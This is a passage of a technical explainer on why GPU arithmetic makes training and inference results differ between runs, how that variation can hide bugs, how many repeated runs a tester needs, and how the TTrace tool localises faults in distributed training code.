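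The route depends on the number of chips, the network between them and the library, so these differences mostly appear between clusters or configurations, though they can also appear between runs. A contributor to the forum thread *Why changing the backends of ddp from NCCL to GLOO* pointed out that slight changes in the network or the ring can alter results even within one library. Huawei's *HCCL_DETERMINISTIC* describes a setting, off by default, that makes these sums repeatable on the company's chips.

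Engineers disagree on which route is safe. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training toolkit, prescribes the ring for deterministic runs. wwwjn (2026), in *Fix batch invariant mode*, switched PyTorch's TorchTitan training code from the ring to the tree on the grounds that the ring was not deterministic. The two may have had different goals, and a ring could meet AMD's but not TorchTitan's. AMD wants repeated runs on the same layout to match, whereas the TorchTitan change was meant to make a trainer match separate text-generation software bit for bit.

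### Batch size

The order of addition can also depend on how many examples the chip processes together. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core its own outputs to calculate in full. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. The same example can therefore produce different results at different batch sizes. Cooper and colleagues found that cuBLAS gave a different result for the first row of a batch than for the same row processed alone. This happened at 11 of the 12 batch sizes they tried, for every matrix shape and every GPU.

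On one machine, the result repeats exactly if the batch stays the same, but a server's batch size changes with the number of people sending requests. To show the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times. The model always took the most probable token, so nothing was deliberately random. The thousand answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

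All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally probable, so a tiny change in the arithmetic was enough to change which one ranked first, and every later token was then computed from different text.

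The remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all thousand answers were identical. The kernels were slower, partly because they could not adapt to small batches and partly because their developers had not yet optimised them much. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed. In a test with a smaller model and a thousand short answers, the total time rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 with an improved attention kernel. Later software reduced the slowdown further, to an average of about 34% according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

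In training, engineers set the batch size themselves, so it mainly causes numerical differences between configurations. A gradient-accumulation test changes the batch size by design, so rounding differences will usually appear even when the code is correct.

### Fused operations

A fused kernel performs several operations without writing the intermediate results to memory. This saves time but changes where rounding happens. The simplest example is the fused multiply-add, which calculates *a* × *b* + *c* and rounds only at the end.

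Two correct programs can get different results for *ab* + *c* when *a* = *b* = 1.0078125, the first bfloat16 number above 1, and *c* = −1.015625. The product *ab* is about 1.01568604. A program that rounds the product to bfloat16 first gets 1.015625, and adding *c* leaves 0. A program that uses a fused operation keeps the extra digits for the addition and gets about 0.000061. The fused result is exact here, but both programs follow the rules of the format.

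Fused attention kernels reorganise the whole calculation. PyTorch does not guarantee that its versions of attention give bit-for-bit identical results, even with the same inputs in the same format. A fused kernel without atomic additions rounds in the same places every time, so fusion alone causes differences only between implementations.

### Chip generations

Modern GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication in tensor cores, special units that process small blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA does not document how these units round internally. Researchers have worked out some of the behaviour from test inputs. Tensor cores cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and the number of digits they carry along the way differs between generations. This source varies only between machines. (A defective chip can also return wrong numbers, but that is a fault and not a legitimate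 difference.)

Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect by running nine matrix multiplications on their three GPUs with everything else fixed. With tensor cores, the A100 and the L40S agreed exactly in all nine cases, and the H100 differed from both every time. The A100 and the L40S use the same tensor-core instruction, while the H100 uses a different one. When the GPUs instead used only standard fused multiply-adds in a fixed order, without tensor cores, all three matched every time. This method took 2.4 times as long for the matrix shapes typical of generating text, and 5.6 times as long for those typical of reading a prompt.

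Cooper and colleagues then compared whole models. Three models with 3 to 8 billion weights answered four sets of mathematics and science questions, always choosing the most probable token. In ordinary bfloat16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in float32. LayerCast reduced the figure to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues' kernels, called ReproFuse, also fix the order of addition. With ReproFuse, only one problem for one model still differed, and they traced the difference to attention, which ReproFuse does not cover. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

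The results also show why extra precision alone does not fully solve the problem. At about 1% of positions, the two best tokens were within 0.1 of each other on the model's logarithmic scale, and at about one position in 10,000 they were within 0.001. Reducing the noise tenfold therefore reduces the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but never to zero.

Comparing generated text exaggerates these differences, because a small numerical difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and that can change the rest of the answer. A training step on a fixed text does not choose tokens, so the same noise would shift its loss only slightly, though these shifts can grow over a long run.

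One apparent hardware difference in the study came from a model's standard prompt rather than from arithmetic. The prompt included the current date, so test runs on different days received different inputs. This alone caused results to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems. A tester who blames rounding for every small disagreement could easily have accepted the difference as noise.

### Why averaging may not help

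Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, argues that rounding noise is structured rather than random. If the noise were random, a tester could reduce it by averaging, since the average of 100 independent runs has a tenth of the noise of a single run.

In each of 10,000 trials, the experiment multiplied a random vector by a random matrix twice, once alone and once as part of a batch of 16. If the differences were independent Gaussian noise of the same typical size, the largest of the 1,024 outputs would be expected to lose its place in 1.36% of trials in bfloat16 and 0.17% in float16, but it never did. Yashwanth attributes this to correlated errors, which push the outputs in a coordinated direction and keep their ranking intact. In support, Yashwanth calculated that 9% of the total covariance lies between different outputs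 in bfloat16 and 47% in float16.

The prediction clearly failed, but the evidence for correlation is weak. The measure ignores the signs of covariances, so small chance covariances add up instead of cancelling. With 10,000 trials and 1,024 outputs, independent Gaussian noise would score about 89%, well above either result. A simpler explanation is that the final rounding makes almost all outputs match exactly, while a few differ by a whole rounding step, like the 256 and 258 above. Such rare differences would seldom affect the two largest outputs, even if the differences were independent of each other.

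The differences repeat, which is better evidence that they are systematic. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated 100 images with the model Emu3.5, both one at a time and in batches. Each procedure reproduced its own images exactly, but none of the batched images matched its counterpart generated alone. On an Apple GPU, Han got the same result from 100 identical calls, but six different results from six ways of splitting the same matrix multiplication. When two implementations add numbers in different fixed orders, the difference between their results on a given input is also fixed, so averaging repeated runs does not change it.

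Averaging over many different inputs can help if the errors are positive on some and negative on others. But some errors always have the same sign. Adding 1 to 256 a thousand times in bfloat16 gives 256 instead of 1256. A tensor core that cuts off digits similarly tends to pull sums towards zero. Its results could differ from those of a chip that rounds to the nearest number by a small, consistent amount on every input, and a subtle bug would look the same. The tester learns more by changing the batch size or the reduction order than by repeating the same run.

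### What deterministic settings cover

The main frameworks have settings that remove some of this variation. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* setting gives the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. It selects the deterministic version of an operation if PyTorch has one, and otherwise stops the program with an error. It also turns off the kinds of autotuning in PyTorch's compiler that affect the numbers.

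Users still have to fix the random seeds and the order of the data themselves. They can also choose warnings instead of errors, but then the fast attention kernels keep using their nondeterministic backward passes. The details have confused experts too. drisspg (2025) corrected earlier advice about FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for custom forms of attention, because that advice made only the forward pass deterministic.

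XLA users can save the autotuner's choices and require the compiler to reuse them, or switch autotuning off. A separate setting excludes nondeterministic operations, and compilation fails if the program needs one that has no deterministic version. OpenXLA warns of a substantial slowdown. For PyTorch, Han says the usual slowdown is a factor of two to five, though PyTorch's own pages give no figure.

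A framework's settings may not apply to kernels that come from elsewhere. AMD found that training runs of DeepSeek-V4, a language model with many kernels of its own, still differed with all the deterministic settings on. The differences came from two groups of these kernels, both in the backward pass. AMD's engineers got matching runs by turning off all the model's special kernels and using a plain version of attention. The plain version needs so much memory that it works only on short texts, so they recommend the setup for checking correctness and not for real training. They also added a test that fails if someone adds a new fused kernel without listing it. Cooper and colleagues found a similar problem when they turned off the less precise TF32 format in PyTorch. Kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, still gave exactly the TF32 results.

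Running the calculation on a CPU doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that the company's math library can return different results from run to run unless the user selects a special mode.

These settings make a program's results repeatable, but don't make them match another program's. A deterministic program can also reproduce the same bug on every run. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, across platforms or between a CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* warns that a different GPU model, library version or number of GPUs can change the results.

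NVIDIA offers a mode in a library of basic GPU operations that gives identical sums on different GPUs. It groups the numbers into a few ranges by size and combines them in a way that does not depend on the chip. This takes 20% to 30% longer for large inputs. So far the mode covers only sums and similar reductions, not matrix multiplication or attention.

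## How does run-to-run variation hide a bug?

Even a difference in the last digit of one sum can grow during training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. After a few thousand steps, two correct runs can have very different weights and still reach almost the same loss. If a bug shifts the loss by less than the usual gap between correct runs, a tester who sees only the final losses cannot tell the faulty run from a correct one.

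### How a one-bit difference grows

In Hugging Face's one-weight example, the difference between two runs shrinks. If their weights differ by *d* before a step, they differ by (1 − η*h*)*d* after it, where η is the learning rate and *h* is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes. With η = 0.02 and *h* = 51, the factor is −0.02, so each step removes 98% of the difference. The loss of a network with several layers also curves downwards in some directions. In those directions *h* is negative, so the factor is above 1 and the difference grows. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

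In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) deterministically trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained it again after changing one starting weight by a single bit, the smallest change a computer can store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the gap had closed to about 0.1 points, but models that began one bit apart still disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average. With a linear model, whose loss never curves downwards, the changed bit had almost no effect.

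Language models drift apart in the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes three runs of a model with 1 billion weights, all with the same starting weights, seed, code and settings. The runs differed by 0.00025% of the overall size of the weights after the first step, and by about 2% after 100 steps, whether or not they used the same machine. Two same-seed runs of a model with 150 million weights were 112% apart by step 1,250. Unrelated sets of weights of equal size would be about 141% apart, which was also the distance between runs with different seeds.

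The growth later slows. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed copies of image classifiers at chosen points in training, then trained each original and its copy identically. Disturbing one weight at the start was enough to send the two to separate solutions, with a region of higher loss between them. Disturbances made after the first 0.5% of training had a much weaker effect, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, however, noise that began only after 50 of the 500 passes still produced nearly the full spread in final accuracy. The likely reason is that their noise continued to the end, as rounding does in a real run, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once.

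In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it learns from, so a small difference can change the training data. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that changing only kernel shapes and reduction order could redirect training and lead to large differences in behaviour. Repeating the same configuration gave bit-identical results in five out of five runs.

### How far apart correct runs end up

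The early systematic measurements used image classifiers. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six networks in sets of 16 identical runs, 2,304 runs in all. Even with every random seed fixed, one network's accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Its accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a difference of 11 pictures in a test set with only 21 camels. Comparing single runs could easily mislead. One network beat another by 0.9 points on average, but its worst run scored 90.4%, below the other's best run at 91.4%. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware alone could cause such variation.

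Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each source of variation, including the initial weights, the order of the data and nondeterministic GPU kernels, while holding the other sources fixed. Every source gave nearly the same spread in loss, with a standard deviation between 0.0072 and 0.0083, and changing one bit gave 0.0068. Removing most of the sources therefore achieves little, because any that remain produce almost as much variation.

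*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result on several kinds of chip, with ten runs per setting for most models. Two runs of a larger image classifier disagreed on 14.68% of test images when only hardware and software noise varied, and on 14.89% when only the seeds did. Overall accuracy was fairly stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.91 points. But the standard deviation for single classes could be 23 times as large as for the whole test set, so a bug that harms one narrow ability may be much harder to detect than the overall score suggests. Zhuang and colleagues also trained small models on a TPU with all 50,000 training images in a single batch, changing only the order of the images. The models would have been identical in exact arithmetic, but their predictions diverged.

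In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) examined how results were distributed across 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments. Standard formulas for comparing averages assume that results follow a bell curve, but 71 of the 122 distributions the researchers tested did not (12 of 28 for image classification and 59 of 94 for time-series forecasting). The forecasting models produced an average of 2.8 unusually bad runs per hundred, against 1.0 for the image models. Larger models did not consistently have a smaller spread, so a tester can't assume that a frontier model varies less than a small one.

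Fewer such measurements exist for language models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives one for a model with 300 million weights, trained five times for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, scores on most benchmarks varied greatly, while perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable. Held-out loss, the average prediction error on text kept out of training, is therefore better for a tester to compare than benchmark scores.

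| Model | What varied | Runs | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-layer image classifier, CIFAR-10 | All sources | 100 | 0.0072 |
| Same | One bit of one weight | 100 | 0.0068 |
| 18-layer image classifier, ImageNet | One bit of one weight | 20 | 0.0026 |
| Small recurrent language model | One bit of one weight | 100 | About 0.0025 (converted from perplexity) |
| Language model, 300 million weights | Initial weights and data order | 5 | 0.0082 |

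### False alarms and missed bugs

Suppose a tester trains one model with each of two implementations and suspects a bug if their held-out losses differ by more than some tolerance. Suppose also that the losses of correct runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.003, close to the lower values in the table. The difference between two correct runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.003, or 0.0042. The tester can choose the tolerance but cannot escape the trade-off:

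| Tolerance | False alarms when neither program has a bug | Misses when a bug shifts the loss by 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 81% | 15% |
| 0.004 | 35% | 54% |
| 0.0083 | 5% | 89% |

If a bug shifts the loss by only 0.0003, the widest of these tolerances would give an alarm in 5.1% of comparisons, almost the same rate as when both programs are correct.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes rebuilding the training of a published model with 150 million weights. The new run was required to stay within 1% of the original on each of 11 held-out sets of text, a fallback tolerance used because nobody had evaluated the same published model twice. The largest gap was 4.7%. To find out why, the team trained the model again with the same seed, and the two rebuilt runs differed by as much as 15.6% on one set. The 1% tolerance was therefore far narrower than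 the ordinary variation between runs.

For a later check on fine-tuning, the researchers set the tolerance using a pair of reference runs. A new run passed if its loss at every step stayed within 1.25 times the largest gap between those two. The check rejected ZeRO-2, a method of dividing the work among chips, whose loss was 0.37 higher on average. It also rejected four of six runs in which two jobs shared the same GPUs, including both runs that used the same settings as the reference runs. With only one reference pair, the researchers could not tell whether sharing had affected training or the tolerance was too narrow. The ZeRO-2 result looks more like a real effect, because its loss was above the reference runs on 44 of 48 steps. The researchers examined that pattern only afterwards, and a rule based on the largest gap does not measure it.

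### How many runs a tester needs

A tester can improve the trade-off by training several models with each implementation and comparing the averages. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final held-out loss among repeated runs of one correct implementation, and δ the shift in average loss that the tester wants to detect. With *n* runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2σ²/*n*). If the tester treats anything beyond 1.96 of these standard deviations as a bug, 5% of comparisons between correct programs give a false alarm. To detect a real shift 80% of the time, the shift must be larger by a further 0.84 standard deviations. So δ = 2.80 × √(2σ²/*n*), which gives

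*n* ≈ 15.7σ² / δ²

Halving the shift quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The table uses the assumed σ of 0.003 and the σ of 0.0082 measured for the language model with 300 million weights.

| Shift in loss (δ) | Runs per implementation, σ = 0.003 | Runs per implementation, σ = 0.0082 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.003 | 16 | 118 |
| 0.001 | 142 | about 1,060 |
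| 0.0003 | 1,570 | about 11,700 |

The largest and smallest shifts come from a comparison of two separately written fine-tuning stacks, described later. If σ is 0.003, a shift of 0.15 is 35 times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, so one pair of runs is enough to detect it. Detecting a shift of 0.0003 takes 3,140 runs in total.

The formula is an approximation. Averages of hundreds of runs come close to a bell curve even when single runs do not, so the irregular shapes that Coakley and Gundersen found matter most when there are few runs. A more serious problem is that the tester has to estimate σ. Five runs with a measured standard deviation of 0.0082 are compatible with a true value from about 0.005 to 0.024, and if it is 0.024, the tester needs eight times as many runs as the measured value implies. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by pooling repeated runs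 of several related models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* does this with three published runs for each of 25 training datasets, which narrows the uncertainty to roughly a fifth either way, provided all 25 have a similar spread.

No developer can repeat a frontier run thousands of times. Even a model with 1 billion weights took about 745 GPU hours to pretrain in that study, so 3,140 runs would take 2.3 million GPU hours. BLOOM trained for three and a half months, and repeating that 3,140 times on the same cluster would take about 900 years. With one run on each side, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 4σ, which is 0.012 or 0.032 for the two values of σ above, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The tester also needs to know σ at full scale to use this threshold, and can't estimate it from a single run.

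### Comparing early and inside the model

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compare the programs before their differences have grown. In the runs with 1 billion weights, the harmless difference was thousands of times smaller after one step than after 100. This is why D3, which compares runs on different numbers of processors, stops after one step.

This comparison misses faults that have not yet had any effect, such as Colossal-AI's repeating data loader. Testers can catch some later faults by loading both programs with the same weights and optimizer state from late in a real run, then comparing the next few steps. They still have to choose the right moment, because a fault that occurs only on one unusual batch would go undetected unless the test included that batch.

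Comparing internal tensors, the arrays of numbers inside the model, also makes a test more sensitive. The loss reduces all of the model's predictions to one number, so a difference inside the model may not show up in it right away. In the 1-billion-weight runs, at least 93 of the 99 weight tensors differed after the first step, but the loss, logged to four digits, first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26. Comparing layer by layer also shows where a difference begins, as with CRADLE.

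The greater sensitivity also picks up harmless differences, so each tensor needs a suitable tolerance. The tester must also match up the two programs' tensors, as Ekka does for serving software. The method works only while both programs hold nearly the same weights. Once two correct runs are 112% apart, as the smaller models were by step 1,250, a difference in one layer is weak evidence of a bug.

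### Sharing seeds and data order

If both programs start from the same weights and read the same texts in the same order, some of the variation affects both equally and cancels out in the difference. Let ρ be the correlation between the final losses of paired runs. The number of pairs needed is then

*n* ≈ 15.7σ²(1 − ρ) / δ²

A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 1,570 pairs to 157. Sharing seeds can help a great deal during training. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares loss curves for a model with 124 million weights. Runs that shared the seeds for both the initial weights and the data order were only 0.0018 to 0.0026 apart on average, although their settings differed. Runs with the same settings but a different seed for the initial weights or the data order were 4.3 to 9 times further apart.

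Pairing runs by seed helps less with final results. In Summers and Dinneen's main experiment, the standard deviation was 0.0072 with all sources of variation and 0.0068 with everything fixed except one bit. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.1 between paired runs, so pairing would save about a tenth of the runs. Training losses stay close even as the weights separate, because runs that share a data order process the same easy and difficult texts at the same step. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) pairs runs by seed to test a training method on a model with 3 billion weights. The method's effect had the same sign for all three seeds on most kinds of task, but ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on a grammar test.

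Two programs given the same seed may still start with different weights or train on different batches, since they can use their random numbers differently. It is safer to give both programs the same file of initial weights and the same list of batches, then check that the weights match exactly before the first step. But this bypasses the code that normally creates the weights and shuffles the data, so the comparison can't find bugs in that code.

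### Using many small runs

Small models take less compute to train repeatedly, but their results can also vary more between runs. When Summers and Dinneen varied the width of their image classifier, the standard deviation of the loss fell from 0.0183 for the narrowest version to 0.0038 for the widest. By the formula, the narrowest would need about 23 times as many runs to detect the same shift. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated each of its language-model experiments three times with the same setup. At 154 million weights, some setups improved performance in one run and reduced it in another, and larger models were also unstable.

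Small models may also differ from large ones in what they learn reliably. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then less alike. The larger models' predictions later became more alike again, but the smallest models' never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The spread measured on small models is therefore an uncertain estimate of a large model's σ.

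Rare failures are a further problem. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four language-model runs that differed only in their seeds. In two, the loss rose sharply and stayed high, while the other two remained stable. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers trained 20 seeds per setting. None of the 20 failed on clean data, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. For some comparisons, they used a learning-rate schedule designed for 15 trillion tokens but had to stop after 20,000 steps, so they could observe only early failures.

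More small runs would narrow the estimate but wouldn't reach the later steps. They also wouldn't reveal bugs that appear only at scale, because they might never execute the faulty code.

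## How large a difference should count as a bug?

Comparing two programs tensor by tensor after a single step avoids most of the variation that builds up over a long run, but some rounding differences remain, so the tester needs a tolerance for each tensor that passes correct code but still catches bugs. TTrace, a 2025 research tool for checking distributed training, measures these tolerances. It trains the same model for one step on several chips and on a single chip, then reruns the single-chip version with slightly altered inputs to estimate the effect of rounding.

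### Matching many chips to one

TTrace's reference implementation runs the model on one device. The candidate, the version under test, divides the work across devices, so it holds the same numbers in different places. For example, if pipeline parallelism puts four layers of an eight-layer model on each of two chips, the second chip's first layer is the model's fifth. Tensor parallelism may also give each chip only half the columns of a matrix. TTrace therefore gives every tensor the same name in both runs and records which part of the full tensor each chip holds.

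Both runs need the same weights and inputs, which a shared random seed does not guarantee. TTrace therefore derives a separate seed from each tensor's standard name, generates the full tensor from that seed, and gives each chip its slice. The full tensor is then the same however engineers split it across chips.

Each program runs one iteration. TTrace records the output of every module (a component such as an attention layer) and the gradients of those outputs and of the weights. It also records the more precise copy of the gradients that the optimizer uses, and the weights after the optimizer's step. Hooks, which are small functions that PyTorch runs when a module finishes, collect most of these tensors. Users have to add calls to record the optimizer's gradients and the updated weights, but the whole set-up takes fewer than ten lines of code. The updated weights matter because a bug can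 leave the gradients correct and still spoil the update. In one Megatron-LM bug, for example, the weights did not change at all under ZeRO.

TTrace then joins the slices into full tensors and compares them with the reference. Joining the slices can expose a bug even before the comparison. In ordinary data parallelism, all chips should hold the same gradients after summing them across chips, so conflicting copies suggest that the software skipped the sum.

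### Isolating the faulty module

A bug in one module corrupts the input to every module after it, so it can cause many mismatches. To find the source, TTrace uses the same hooks to replace each module's input with a generated tensor that is identical in both runs. A correct module then matches the reference even if the module before it is faulty, and any module that still differs is a likely source of the bug.

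TTrace's main example is a wrong embedding mask. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model's first layer looks up the row for each token in the text. Tensor parallelism divides the table among chips. With a vocabulary of eight tokens, one chip might hold rows 0 to 3 and another rows 4 to 7. For token 5, the first chip should contribute zeros and the second should contribute row 5, so that their sum is row 5. The mask marks the tokens for which each chip should contribute zeros. If the mask is wrong, a chip can add an unrelated row to the sum or leave out the right one.

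The resulting error is large in the first few layers, but the later layers, which are correct, reduce it. A tester who compared only the model's final output would see much less of it. If the tester overwrites the layers' inputs, the later layers should match the reference, leaving the embedding as the only likely source of the error.

### Why a fixed tolerance fails

Developers usually choose a tolerance by experience or by number format, then apply it everywhere. The rule in D3, for example, is too strict for a bfloat16 output of 0.5. It allows a difference of 0.00055, but the bfloat16 numbers just above 0.5 are 0.0039 apart, so a correct program would fail as soon as one value rounded the other way. The same rule is far too loose for a gradient of 0.00001, because a program could double the gradient, set it to zero or reverse its sign and still pass.

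Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *OpGuard* that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in a model's raw scores for the next token but serious in a loss or a normalization constant. They also tried fixed tolerances on 20 faults from training at ByteDance, without suppressing ordinary nondeterminism. They found the exact faulty operation in ten cases with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and in seven with 10⁻³.

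TTrace removes the problem of scale by using a relative error. If *A* is the candidate's tensor and *B* the reference's, the error is

‖A − B‖ / ‖B‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a tensor's squared entries. Doubling a gradient now gives an error of 1 whether its entries are near 0.00001 or near 1,000. A single relative tolerance would still not suit every tensor, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer and some modules amplify them more than others.

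### Measuring the tolerance

TTrace runs the reference on an input *X* and records every tensor. It then runs the same program on *X* + Δ*X*, where Δ*X* is a small random change of about machine epsilon (ε) relative to *X*. If F_l is the reference's output after layer *l*, the change in that output is

T_l = ‖F_l(X + ΔX) − F_l(X)‖ / ‖F_l(X)‖

The candidate's output H_l, on the original input, has the error

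E_l = ‖H_l(X) − F_l(X)‖ / ‖F_l(X)‖

TTrace treats the candidate as faulty if E_l behaves drastically differently from T_l. If altering the input changes a bfloat16 tensor by 0.009, slightly more than ε, a candidate error of 0.012 could easily be rounding, but an error of 0.8 could not.

The method works because a rounding error in an early layer reaches the later layers as a slightly changed input, so the model should magnify rounding errors and small input changes by similar factors. The second run also rounds differently in every layer because its numbers are slightly different. The tester therefore doesn't need to analyze each kernel separately, and an extra measurement takes only one more step of the reference.

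The measurement can still miss some harmless differences. Both reference runs use the same kernels, so errors that always go in the same direction largely cancel when TTrace subtracts one run from the other. These errors may not cancel between the reference and a candidate that uses different kernels or chips. For example, a tensor core that truncates extra digits could push a correct candidate past the tolerance. TTrace's default experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs of the same type, which avoids differences between chip generations.

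### Why rounding errors should stay small

A measured tolerance is useful only if the model doesn't magnify tiny changes so much that rounding hides the bugs. TTrace's developers express this condition as smoothness. A layer *f* is smooth if, for small changes,

‖f(X + ΔX) − f(X)‖ ≤ C‖ΔX‖

with *C* close to 1. The number *C*, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how far the layer can stretch a change in its input. The analysis also assumes that the computed version of the layer is about as smooth as the exact one, and that each layer adds a rounding error of at most C′ε, where C′ is another constant.

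Let *e*_l be the size of the error after *l* layers. It consists of the previous error, stretched by the layer, and the layer's own rounding error:

e_l ≤ C × e_(l−1) + C′ε

Starting from zero error and applying this to *L* layers gives

e_L ≤ C′ε × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(L−1))

If *C* is 1, the sum in brackets is *L*, so the error grows in proportion to the model's depth. The expected relative error is therefore O(L·ε) when the activations stay roughly the same size from layer to layer.

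A *C* slightly above 1 does little harm. The TTrace paper proves that a transformer layer with standard random weights very probably has a *C* of at most 1 + O(1/√d), where *d* is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a *d* of 16,384. If the unknown constant in the O(1/√d) term is 1, *C* is 1.0078 and the sum is 213, compared with 126 when *C* is exactly 1. If *C* were 1.1, the sum would be about 1.6 million and the bound would be useless.

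The gradient for layer *l* has come back through *L* + 1 − *l* layers, each of which can stretch its error by a factor of up to *C*. The bound on its expected relative error is

O(C^(L+1−l) × ε)

Here *C* limits the stretching in the backward pass, and the proof assumes that this pass is numerically stable. The bound is loosest for the first layers. With 126 layers and a *C* of 1.01, the bound for the first layer is about 3.5 times the bound for the last.

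These bounds show why rounding errors need not explode, but they are too loose to serve as tolerances. For 128 layers in bfloat16, L·ε is exactly 1, so a test based on it could accept an error as large as the tensor. Measured errors in bfloat16 models of up to 128 layers were much smaller, about the size of ε, and rose only gradually with depth. Text length and the number and size of the attention heads made almost no difference.

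The developers also tested 8-bit training. It multiplies matrices in 8 bits but stores the intermediate results in bfloat16, so they kept the perturbation at bfloat16's ε. The errors again did not grow exponentially.

### What TTrace found

The developers tested TTrace on Megatron-LM and its companion library TransformerEngine, NVIDIA's collection of fast model components. They reproduced 11 known silent bugs in old versions of the code, and TTrace detected all of them. They then tried combinations of parallel techniques on the latest stable releases and found three new bugs. NVIDIA confirmed all three and fixed two before the developers reported the results.

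| Kind of fault | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | 8 | The software recomputes discarded results from an outdated input |
| Wrong communication | 4 | Chips training with 8-bit numbers exchange data with the wrong group of chips |
| Missing communication | 2 | Chips fail to synchronize the weights of a normalization layer |

Two of the known bugs scaled the loss wrongly, one under data parallelism and one under context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips. As with the gradient-accumulation bug, dividing up the work changed how the software weighted the loss.

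TTrace's developers plotted the errors from two bugs: the wrong embedding mask, and a fault that gave every layer wrong gradients when communication overlapped with computation. Both produced errors of around 100ε, compared with about ε for rounding. In bfloat16, 100ε is 0.78, so the errors were about three-quarters the size of the tensors themselves. Almost any sensible relative tolerance would catch errors that large, so these examples don't show how well TTrace handles borderline cases.

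The mask bug took more than 4,000 steps to show in the loss. Training the reference long enough to reveal a 3% gap took 6 hours and 40 minutes, whereas TTrace identified the bug in 54 seconds. Part of that time saving depends on the 3% criterion. If the loss is about 3, a 3% gap is 0.09, which is eleven times the standard deviation measured for the language model with 300 million weights. A tester with a narrower tolerance might have stopped earlier, but the loss still wouldn't have shown that the bug was in the embedding.

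These tests compare Megatron-LM on several devices with Megatron-LM on one, so they can reveal mistakes in how the work is divided. If both runs share a mistake in the model code, their results will agree and the tests will miss it. The reference model also has to fit on a single device, which the largest models do not. The developers suggest moving part of the calculation to the CPU, which has more memory but is slower, or letting the reference use a few parallel techniques that engineers have already verified. Their own tests used models small enough for one device and still revealed many bugs in the distributed code. The developers of a popular open-source training framework have since adopted the method in their work.

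### Faults smaller than the tolerance

Zhou and colleagues also tried TTrace on the 20 ByteDance faults. Only four had a native single-device version to use as a reference, so for the others they supplied one that ran on several devices. TTrace flagged 11 of the 20. For those 11, it narrowed the search to an average of about seven modules and 46 kernels, which is still a lot of code for an engineer to examine.

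TTrace missed all the faults that involved extremely small corruptions, nondeterministic kernels or intermittent races. A race is a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Recording full tensors also changed the timing enough to make some races harder to reproduce.

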